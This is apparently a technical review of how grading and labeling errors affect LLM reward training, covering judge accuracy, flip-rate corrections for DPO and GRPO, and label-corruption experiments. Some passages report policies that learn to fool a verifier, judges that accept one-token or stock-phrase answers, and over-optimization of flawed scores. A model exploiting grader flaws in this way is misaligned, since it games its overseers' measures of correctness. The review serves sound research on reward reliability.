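Graders in 2024 made many mistakes even on right-over-wrong pairs, which should be easier to label. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had four models each answer questions from five benchmarks, 32 times per question. They marked the answers using the benchmarks' own answer keys and automatic tests, then paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model. The best reward model chose the correct answer 69% of the time, and Claude 3.5, prompted as a judge, did so 68% of the time. Claude's accuracy ranged from 86% on competition mathematics to 54% on programs. The pairs were harder than a random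 selection would be, because Frick and colleagues left out most questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

Errors were about as common in more general preference data. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compiled error rates from studies published in 2023 and 2024. The rates were 19% to 37% for crowd workers, 15% to about 41% for LLM judges and 21% to 37% for reward models, which the paper summarized as 20% to 40%. Most of this data concerned summaries and conversations, where two careful people can prefer different answers, so part of the "error" is probably just disagreement.

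Newer judges do much better on standard comparisons. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models. The best judge matched the benchmark's labels on 95.5% of the pairs. But some RewardBench pairs use a bug that was deliberately added to a working program, and such bugs may be easier to spot than the mistakes models make on their own.

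Recent judges still vary widely in accuracy on difficult cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors. In one of them, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on rubrics, which are lists of criteria an answer should meet. On the harder half of the disputed criteria, the judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to criteria the answer met and criteria it didn't, so guessing would score 50%.

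### False positives and false negatives

Many graders accept or reject one answer at a time. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The balance between the two differs by type of grader.

Programs that compare an answer with an answer key err mostly by rejecting correct answers (false negatives). Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. A program may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, for example. The study used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct, and its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on 1,000 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

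Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a similar program had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check confirmed 199 out of a sample of 200. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. The model had written about a million answers, so if the program accepted most of the others, it rejected roughly a tenth of the correct answers. The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation.

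Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers without using human or model labels. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection had to be a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, yet they disagreed half the time. Spaces and punctuation caused most of the library's failures. The percentages are not error rates for real answers, because models don't write all these variants equally often.

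One of Xin's checkers also produced a false positive by accepting 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted any number that was off by one, provided the correct answer was at least 10,000.

Software tests more often accept wrong answers, because a faulty program passes if no test reaches the fault. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many automatically generated tests to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and caught a lot of wrong code that the original tests had missed. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extra tests lowered models' pass rates by up to 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had. But a larger set of tests can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined one model's programs for another set of problems, MBPP, looking at every program that earned a reward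 on the original tests but failed the extended ones. Only about half of these programs were really wrong.

Who writes the tests also matters. Rajan (2026), another study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Language models used as graders tend to be too lenient. The table gives results that Gupta and Joshi collected. The first two rows come from Cai and colleagues (2025), who compared a rule-based grader with a language model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The rubric results use the verdicts of a panel of leading models as the reference.

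| Grader | Tested on | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Weak LLM judge | Medical rubrics | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak LLM judge | Science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Answers with artificial errors | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The reward model in the last row is an exception, and Huang and colleagues report another. They gave language models the answer key and the answers that a rule had not accepted, about 17% of which were correct. A model with 7 billion parameters accepted 59% of the correct answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted only about 3% of the wrong answers.

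The flip rate, the share of preference pairs whose label favors the wrong answer, can differ from the error rates for single answers. Suppose the language model in the second row judges one correct and one wrong answer, and its errors are independent. It accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one 56% of the time (0.838 × 0.664), and does the reverse 5% of the time (0.162 × 0.336). Otherwise it gives both answers the same verdict, so the pair gets no label. About 9% of the labels therefore favor the wrong answer, much lower than either error rate.

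The result is worse if correct answers are rare. If only one answer in ten is correct, 78% of the answers this grader accepts are wrong. Many pairs that seem to rank a correct answer above a wrong one would then contain no correct answer, and the chosen answer in such a pair may be no better than the rejected one.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several judges can vote on a label, but this helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

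$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their errors are unrelated ($\bar{\phi} = 0$), and as one if they all fail on exactly the same items ($\bar{\phi} = 1$). The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, three judges would count as about 1.7, and any number of judges would count as at most 2.6.

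The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On RewardBench and two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer would need trusted labels to know which judge was best. Weighting the votes by statistical methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equally large panel of independent judges.

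All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels removes many errors, but not those the judges share.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest error correlation (0.60). When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.456. Some items were ambiguous, so a shared "error" may just be a reasonable minority view. But on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

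Errors can also cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a second study by Xin, which looked at eight answers to each question and found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on the same question. Question difficulty may explain part of this correlation. But if the checker can't parse the form a correct answer naturally takes, it will reject that answer every time, and sampling more answers won't help.

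### When the answers change

Nearly all these measurements use a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change during training, and the grader's error rate can change with them.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much more often a judge can accept wrong solutions when a stronger model wrote them. Fifteen models solved problems with known answers and then judged one another's solutions without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong math solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder questions don't explain the difference, since the comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once. Weaker models often made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then build a consistent argument on it.

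Difficulty mattered more for correct solutions, which the judges rejected more often on hard problems. The judges tended to work out their own answer first and compare it with the solution. In 39% of the false negatives on hard problems, the judge's own answer contained a mistake. On the hardest mathematical problems, stronger judges did little better, and balanced accuracy leveled off at around 65%.

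These results compare different models, so they only suggest what might happen to one model as it improves. Frick and colleagues saw a related problem, without any training, when they used reward models to pick the best of up to 32 programs. Many of the reward models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct program, but also a wrong one that the reward model scores highly.

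Evidence on whether labels become less accurate during training is mixed. In a run by He and colleagues (2026), described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the label was the majority vote among the policy's own answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In a study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, a weak judge credited the policy with meeting more and more medical criteria as training went on. The undeserved share of this new credit grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

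Other graders were more stable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found no growth in wrongly rewarded programs even when training ran twice as long. Xu and colleagues checked a rule-based grader throughout training and found that false negatives made up about 20% of the policy's answers on average. They also report that the share of questions with at least one false negative rose to about half by the end. Because that share is cumulative, its rise doesn't show that the grader was getting worse.

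A grader that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may not stay accurate in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to recognize correct answers more accurately, and the policy then learned to fool it. Policies can also produce answers that no ordinary audit would include. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi discuss, tested graders on answers that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of them and GPT-4o accepted 15%.

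In ordinary DPO, where grading ends before training begins, developers can largely avoid this problem by auditing a sample of the pairs that the policy will learn from. If they generate new answers for another round, they need a new audit.

When grading continues during training, the reward is a poor warning sign of grading errors, because it rises whether the policy gives more correct answers or more wrong ones that the grader accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the information available during training is generally not enough to detect these accepted errors, so developers need separate checks of correctness. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, using the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

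## What theory says about wrong labels

Wrong labels can slow training down or lead the policy to learn something false, depending more on the pattern of the errors than on their number. In the simplest pattern, every label has the same chance of being reversed, whatever the two answers look like.

### Random flips

Let $p$ be the probability that answer $y_1$ truly beats answer $y_2$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate. A label favors $y_1$ if $y_1$ won and the label stayed as it was, or if $y_1$ lost and the label flipped. The share of labels that favor $y_1$ is therefore

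$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

The table shows what happens when $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

| True preference $p$ | Observed preference $q$ | True log-odds | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 4.60 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | infinite | 0.85 |

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, $q$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the better answer still gets most of the labels. DPO's loss fits $\beta[h_\theta(y_1) - h_\theta(y_2)]$ to the log-odds $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With enough data with these flipped labels, the policy learns to prefer the better answer, but too weakly, and the strongest preferences are weakened the most.

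This reasoning assumes that the policy can match every preference and sees many labels, but neither is guaranteed. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that random flips can leave a standard training method little better than guessing when the class of scoring functions is restricted. A very flexible policy can instead memorize the flipped labels, because most datasets hold only one label per pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that neural networks learn general patterns first and fit the wrong labels later, which is a reason to stop training early.

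*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) models the case in between. It treats the log-odds that one answer is preferred to the other as a weighted sum of the differences between their features. The weights have a direction (how much each feature counts relative to the others) and a scale (how confident the preferences are). If the features are distributed symmetrically, random label flips shrink the scale but don't change the direction.

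### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, a different loss can undo the shrinkage. Write $L(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with $w$ as the chosen answer, and $L(l,w)$ for the loss on the same pair with the roles swapped. The aim is a new loss $\hat L$ that equals the clean loss on average, whichever answer is really better:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat L(w,l) + \varepsilon \hat L(l,w) = L(w,l)$$

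$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat L(l,w) + \varepsilon \hat L(w,l) = L(l,w)$$

Multiplying the first line by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, removes $\hat L(l,w)$. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$, what remains is

$$\hat L(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adjusts the DPO loss so that its average over random label flips equals the loss on clean labels. Suppose that labels are flipped with probability $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and the policy favors the better answer by log-odds of 1. The clean loss is 0.313. The robust loss is −0.437 if the label is right and 2.063 if it is flipped, so its average is $0.7 \times (-0.437) + 0.3 \times 2.063 = 0.313$.

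The idea is older than DPO. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives a general version from 2013, by Natarajan and colleagues, for classifiers trained on labels whose two kinds of error can have different rates. Its denominator is one minus the sum of the two rates. Swapping the answers in a pair turns one kind of error into the other, so for preference pairs both rates equal $\varepsilon$.

The correction needs the right value of $\varepsilon$. If a developer enters $\varepsilon'$ instead, the loss aims for a preference of

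$$\frac{q - \varepsilon'}{1 - 2\varepsilon'}$$

For an observed preference of 0.66, correcting with a flip rate of 0.3 recovers the true preference of 0.90. A rate of 0.2 gives 0.77, which is too low but closer than 0.66. A rate of 0.4 gives 1.30, which isn't a probability, and the policy can lower its loss indefinitely by becoming more confident. The labels alone generally don't determine the flip rate, since 0.66 is equally consistent with a flip rate of 0.3 and a true preference of 0.90, or with no flips and a true preference of 0.66. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is known and suggest tuning it by cross-validation. According to *Peer Loss Functions*, estimating such rates requires clean labels, several noisy labels per example or further assumptions. A later section covers corrections that use gold labels.

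When the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is close to 0.5, even using its correct value causes problems, because the robust DPO formula divides by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is close to zero. In DPO, the weight on a pair's gradient shrinks toward zero as the policy comes to agree with the label. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to this weight, so it never shrinks to zero, even on a flipped label that the policy has already memorized. They also show that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels to reach the same guarantee.

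| Flip rate | Constant added to the push | Pairs needed per clean pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 6.3 |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 100 |

The sample-size result holds for log-linear policies, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and it requires the reference model's answers to cover those features well. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove.

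Even so, the last column helps explain why discarding most of the data can be worthwhile. Yao and colleagues' wrong-over-wrong labels are 55.3% accurate on average, and a developer would need about 89 pairs with labels that accurate to match one clean pair. Their best method is 70.9% accurate, which lowers the number to about 6 pairs, or 57 including the nine in ten that its threshold discards. The two accuracy figures come from different graders and count ties as errors, so the comparison is only an illustration.

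Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a gentler correction. It minimizes $(1-\varepsilon)L(w,l) + \varepsilon L(l,w)$, which adds the second term instead of subtracting it as robust DPO does, and omits the division. This stops the policy from becoming too confident but doesn't undo the shrinkage. If one answer always wins under the true preferences and labels are flipped at a rate of $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the target preference for that answer is 0.70 with ordinary DPO, 0.58 with conservative DPO and 1 with robust DPO.

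Another option puts the flip formula inside the logarithm:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)\big], \qquad z = \beta\,[h_\theta(w) - h_\theta(l)]$$

Xu and colleagues prove that this loss has its minimum in the same place as the clean DPO loss, provided the flip rates are accurate. Chowdhury and colleagues object that its average differs from the clean loss, but the goal of training is to find the minimum. This loss also can't fall below $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, which limits how much the model gains by memorizing a label.

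### Pairs from a yes/no grader

Suppose a yes/no grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, its errors are independent, and 20% of the policy's answers are correct. A developer samples two answers to a question and keeps the pair if the grader accepts one and rejects the other.

The grader correctly accepts $0.2 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of all answers and wrongly accepts $0.8 \times 0.3 = 24\%$, or 42% in total, so only 43% of the accepted answers are correct. It rejects the other 58%, of which 97% are wrong. Multiplying these shares shows that 41% of the labeled pairs rank a correct answer above a wrong one, and 55% rank one wrong answer above another. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of correct answers, in percent.

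| Correct answers | Right over wrong | Wrong over wrong | Right over right | Wrong over right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 86 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 41 | 55 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 66 | 22 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| 80 | 59 | 4.9 | 34 | 2.8 |

Very few labels put a wrong answer above a correct one. The larger problem on hard questions is that most labels carry no information. The grader doesn't measure which of two wrong answers is less wrong, so it is equally likely to rank them either way. Each such label pushes the policy toward one of the two answers at random, but on average these labels pull it toward treating both equally.

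The right flip rate for robust DPO here is therefore the share of labels that point the wrong way among pairs with exactly one correct answer. At 20% correct, that share is $2.0/(41.4+2.0)$, or 4.5%. A developer who audits all the pairs might find that only 41% are right-over-wrong and mistakenly conclude that 59% of the labels are flipped. The arbitrary pairs need no correction, because a true preference of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any $\varepsilon$, but they still add noise.

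A single number summarizes this grader. Youden's index is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $J = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the grader orders them correctly with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ and incorrectly with probability $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$. The difference between these probabilities is 0.6, and it equals $J$ for any pair of rates. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a coin flip. For a preference label with flip rate $\varepsilon$, the matching quantity is $1-2\varepsilon$, which is the denominator in robust DPO.

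### The same grader in reinforcement learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ does when the grader's verdicts serve directly as rewards. They studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Correct answers earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR. Subtracting the average leaves the difference between them, $J$, unchanged. In the simplest version of the model, the probability $b$ of a wrong answer changes at the rate

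$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s(b)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right apart from $J$ and the leading minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training drifts. If it is negative, wrong answers take over.

For the grader above, with 80% of answers wrong, $J/s$ is $0.6/0.49$, or about 1.2. For a perfect grader it is $1/0.4 = 2.5$, so learning starts about half as fast with the flawed grader. The gap widens once few wrong answers remain, because $b$ then falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ under a perfect grader but only $1/t$ under one that sometimes rejects correct answers. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold takes about 3 times as much training with the perfect grader and 10 times as much with the other. With unlimited training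 both reach the same accuracy, which is why Rad and colleagues describe the noise as affecting the "rate, not fate" of learning.

The policy must already produce a correct answer sometimes, because the model can't create one from nothing. The equation also applies to one question at a time, so an average $J$ can mislead. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* places ordinary software tests well inside the region where $J$ is positive, which fits its finding that wrongly rewarded programs didn't become more common overall. But the rewards given to programs with real bugs were concentrated on certain tasks, which were predictable without running any code. If $J$ is negative on a tenth of the questions, the theory predicts that the policy gets worse on those while the average improves.

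### Errors that depend on the answer

The analysis so far assumes that a grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Many real errors also depend on some other feature, such as length. The flip formula still applies, but the flip rate then varies from pair to pair and can exceed one half for some pairs.

Suppose a grader is biased toward long answers. The correct answer is the shorter one in 30% of pairs, and the grader mislabels 80% of those. It mislabels 5% of the other 70%, where the correct answer is longer. The average flip rate of 27.5% can look tolerable even though most labels are wrong when the correct answer is shorter.

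More data doesn't remove the grader's bias. With 100 labels of the first kind, the share that favors the wrong answer would be 80%, give or take 4 points, and with 10,000 it would still be 80%, give or take 0.4. Random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, but here the policy learns the grader's bias more exactly.

Correcting for the average flip rate doesn't help either. Subtracting one half from the corrected preference gives

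$$\frac{q-\varepsilon'}{1-2\varepsilon'} - \frac12 = \frac{q - \frac12}{1-2\varepsilon'}$$

The correction moves every preference further from one half and never changes which answer is preferred. In the example, the correct short answer has an observed preference of 0.20. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon' = 0.275$ turns this into −0.17, so training pushes the policy toward unlimited confidence in the wrong answer.

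In Luo and colleagues' picture, flips that depend on the answer change the direction of the weights as well as shrinking them. Their extreme case is a grader that flips labels exactly where a correct rule and some other rule disagree. The resulting labels are the ones the other rule would have produced, so DPO learns that rule. Their proposed correction starts from a DPO fit, so it stays close to the same mistake.

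They also simulated a milder case, in which flips were more likely along a feature unrelated to the true preference. With bell-curve (Gaussian) features, the learned weights still pointed in the right direction. With skewed features, DPO's weights were 34 degrees off on average, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the true labels. Robust DPO was also 34 degrees off, but it brought the scale of the weights closer to the truth, which is the part of the problem it can fix. When 40% of the labels were flipped, no method recovered the direction.

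A natural response is to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Xu and colleagues do this with a small model that predicts $\varepsilon$ from the answers' lengths, their probability under the policy and the gap between their implied rewards. If the estimate is above one half, training can treat the label as reversed. They prove that training recovers the right policy if the flip model is accurate, and the right flip model if the policy is accurate. Neither proof covers the start of training, when both may be wrong. All the features also stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so the model can learn that pairs with a large difference in length are unreliable, but not that the grader favors the longer answer.

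There is also a limit to how well any method can spot individual flips. If the true preference for one answer is 90%, one label in ten favors the other answer without any flip. Luo and colleagues show that even a method that knows every true preference would misjudge 10% of such labels, assuming that flipped and unflipped labels are equally common. Finding every flip among 20,000 pairs would require log-odds of around 10 on all of them, or true preferences above 99.99%.

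### Optimizing against a flawed score

A bias that rarely matters at first can come to dominate after training. The reason lies in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, given earlier. Suppose the grader's score is the true reward plus an error, $r(x,y) + \delta(x,y)$. Training to the optimum then gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\delta(x,y)/\beta}$$

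The first two factors are the policy the developer wanted. The last multiplies each answer's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with the grader's error. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that the grader overrates by 1 becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to an answer it scores accurately. With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes 22,000 times as likely.

For example, a reference model might give a correct answer 20% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 79% of the time, and a wrong answer with some special feature 1% of the time. The grader rightly scores correct answers 1 and ordinary wrong answers 0, but it gives the special wrong answers 1.5. When two answers are drawn from the reference model and exactly one is correct, the grader ranks the correct one higher almost 99% of the time.

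| $\beta$ | Correct answers | Special wrong answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 1% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 39% | 3% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 8% | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 19% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 61% | 37% | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% | 1.44 |

As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising, while accuracy peaks at 71% and then collapses. Two identities describe this in general. If $\lambda = 1/\beta$ measures how hard training optimizes, and $\hat r$ is the grader's score, then

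$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat r), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \hat r)$$

where the averages are over the current policy's answers. A variance can't be negative, so more optimization never lowers the average score. The true reward improves only while it is positively correlated with the score among the answers the policy now gives. In the example, the correlation is positive at first, because most differences in score are between correct answers and ordinary wrong ones. Once the ordinary wrong answers have nearly disappeared, the main remaining difference is between correct answers and overrated ones, and the correlation turns negative.

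Gupta and Joshi trace this concern to earlier reinforcement learning work showing that a policy can exploit a proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, and that it eventually over-optimizes a learned proxy. The same formula describes DPO if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the grader's score as the reward and the pairs cover every kind of answer. If no pair contains the special answers, their probability depends on how the policy generalizes from the pairs it was trained on.

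### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The formula above describes the end point of training, but most training stops before reaching it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyze which answers gain probability during training, and find that some reward errors do no harm and others help.

Their mathematical setting is simple. There is one question with a finite list of answers. The policy is a linear softmax policy, which gives each answer a score (its logit) equal to a weighted sum of its features and turns the scores into probabilities. Training follows exact gradients in very small steps, with no sampling noise. If the answers share no features, the logit of answer $y$ grows at the rate

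$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains if it beats the average, but the gain is also proportional to how often the policy already gives it.

This leads to the following classification:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn the bad answer |
| A bad answer scores above average but below the best, and is likelier than the best at the start | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
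| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the starting average | Benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer gets a wrong score but is very unlikely at the start | Benign |
| A mediocre answer scores too low, and is likelier than the best at the start | Beneficial: the policy can avoid getting stuck |

The entry on unlikely answers is consistent with the example with the special feature, where 1% of answers took over, because the two differ in length of training. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy stays close to the one it would have learned from the true reward, but only up to a fixed time, and the allowed starting probability shrinks exponentially as that time grows. With feature vectors of length 1, a reward error of 1 and one unit of training time, the theorem guarantees that the two policies stay within 1% of each other only if the starting probability is below about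 one in a million.

#### Why mediocre answers can hold a policy back

Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and starting probability 1%, a mediocre answer has reward 0.8 and starting probability 30%, and 69 equally likely bad answers with reward −1 share the remaining 69%. The average reward is −0.44, so the best answer is 1.44 above the average and the mediocre one is 1.24 above it. Multiplying each difference by the answer's probability gives the growth rate of its logit, which is 0.014 for the best answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's logit grows 26 times as fast, and the best answer loses probability despite having the highest reward.

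The problem gets worse as the policy gives the mediocre answer more often. The average reward approaches 0.8, so the best answer's reward is only 0.2 above average, and the policy now almost never gives that answer. Both factors in the growth rate are small, so training stalls. If the grader had mistakenly given the mediocre answer −1, that answer's logit would have shrunk slightly and the best answer would have gained probability from the first step.

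The main theorem compares the time needed to get close to the best reward in these two cases. The difference can be arbitrarily large if the best answer starts out rare enough. In the proof, escaping from the mediocre answer takes time of at least order $\pi_0^{-14/13}$, where $\pi_0$ is the best answer's starting probability, while the time with the mistaken reward is at most of order $\pi_0^{-1}$. The guaranteed ratio therefore grows slowly, as $\pi_0^{-1/13}$, though the true ratio may be larger.

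How long the policy stalls also depends on how similar the answers are. If the best and the mediocre answer have features that point in similar directions, learning one helps the policy learn the other, and it need not stall. If the features point in opposite directions, the policy stalls for longer and may never reach the best answer.

#### Partial credit with two constraints

Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training the language model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They used ordinary prompts with two added instructions that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. They compared two rewards: one gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

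When the model started out much better at one instruction than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. In some runs with very unequal starting rates, though, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. When the starting rates were about equal, both rewards tended to work. An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal if the model never follows both instructions. Shang and colleagues cite work in which training began with partial credit for this reason and switched later.

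These results are relevant to the partial-credit scores described earlier. A puzzle answer with two of three blanks right is mediocre in this sense, and a policy that usually gets two right could stop improving at that level.

#### Which ranking errors to count

The theory also suggests that ordinary ranking accuracy is a poor way to choose a reward model, because it counts benign mistakes as much as harmful ones. Shang and colleagues changed the measure so that a wrong ranking doesn't count if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The new measure usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy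 was likely to produce didn't help consistently, although the theory suggests it should.

All of this concerns policy-gradient training, in which the policy learns from its own answers. The stalling mechanism doesn't carry over directly to DPO. With the same simple policy, a DPO step raises the chosen answer's logit and lowers the rejected one's by an amount that doesn't depend on how often the policy gives either answer. A rare correct answer's logit therefore rises as much as a common one's, as long as the answer appears in a pair. Partial credit matters in DPO mainly because it determines which pairs exist. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a mediocre answer and a bad one tie, so they don't form a pair.

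## Experiments that add errors on purpose

Researchers can test these predictions by adding errors to labels on purpose. They take labels that they treat as gold, corrupt a known share, train a policy on the result and evaluate it with the original labels or with the grader that produced them. They then compare it with a policy trained on the intact labels to see how much worse the errors made it. Because the researchers choose the errors, they know how many there are and what they depend on, which nobody knows for ordinary silver labels.

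### Flipped preference pairs

Gao and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with DPO. Their policy was T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, which they trained to summarize Reddit posts and, separately, to reply helpfully in conversations. A reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, which they grouped at random into four pairs. They then produced wrong labels in three ways:

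- Random errors reverse every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic errors come from a simulated judge that picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the gold scores. Like a person, this judge errs mostly on close pairs.
- Gaussian errors imitate an inaccurate reward model. They add bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\delta$ to each gold score and then compare the noisy scores.

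Gao and colleagues adjusted $\gamma$ and $\delta$ until the intended share of labels was wrong. Their settings for summaries at a 20% flip rate imply the following chances of a wrong label, in percent.

| Gap between gold scores | Random | Stochastic | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 36 | 41 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 9 |

After training, the gold reward model compared the policy's answers with those of the starting model. Below a 30% flip rate, each 10-point increase lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half of the comparisons at a flip rate of 45%, but fewer than half at 50%, where the labels are random. This faster decline at high flip rates fits the theory, in which the number of pairs needed grows faster and faster as the flip rate approaches 50%.

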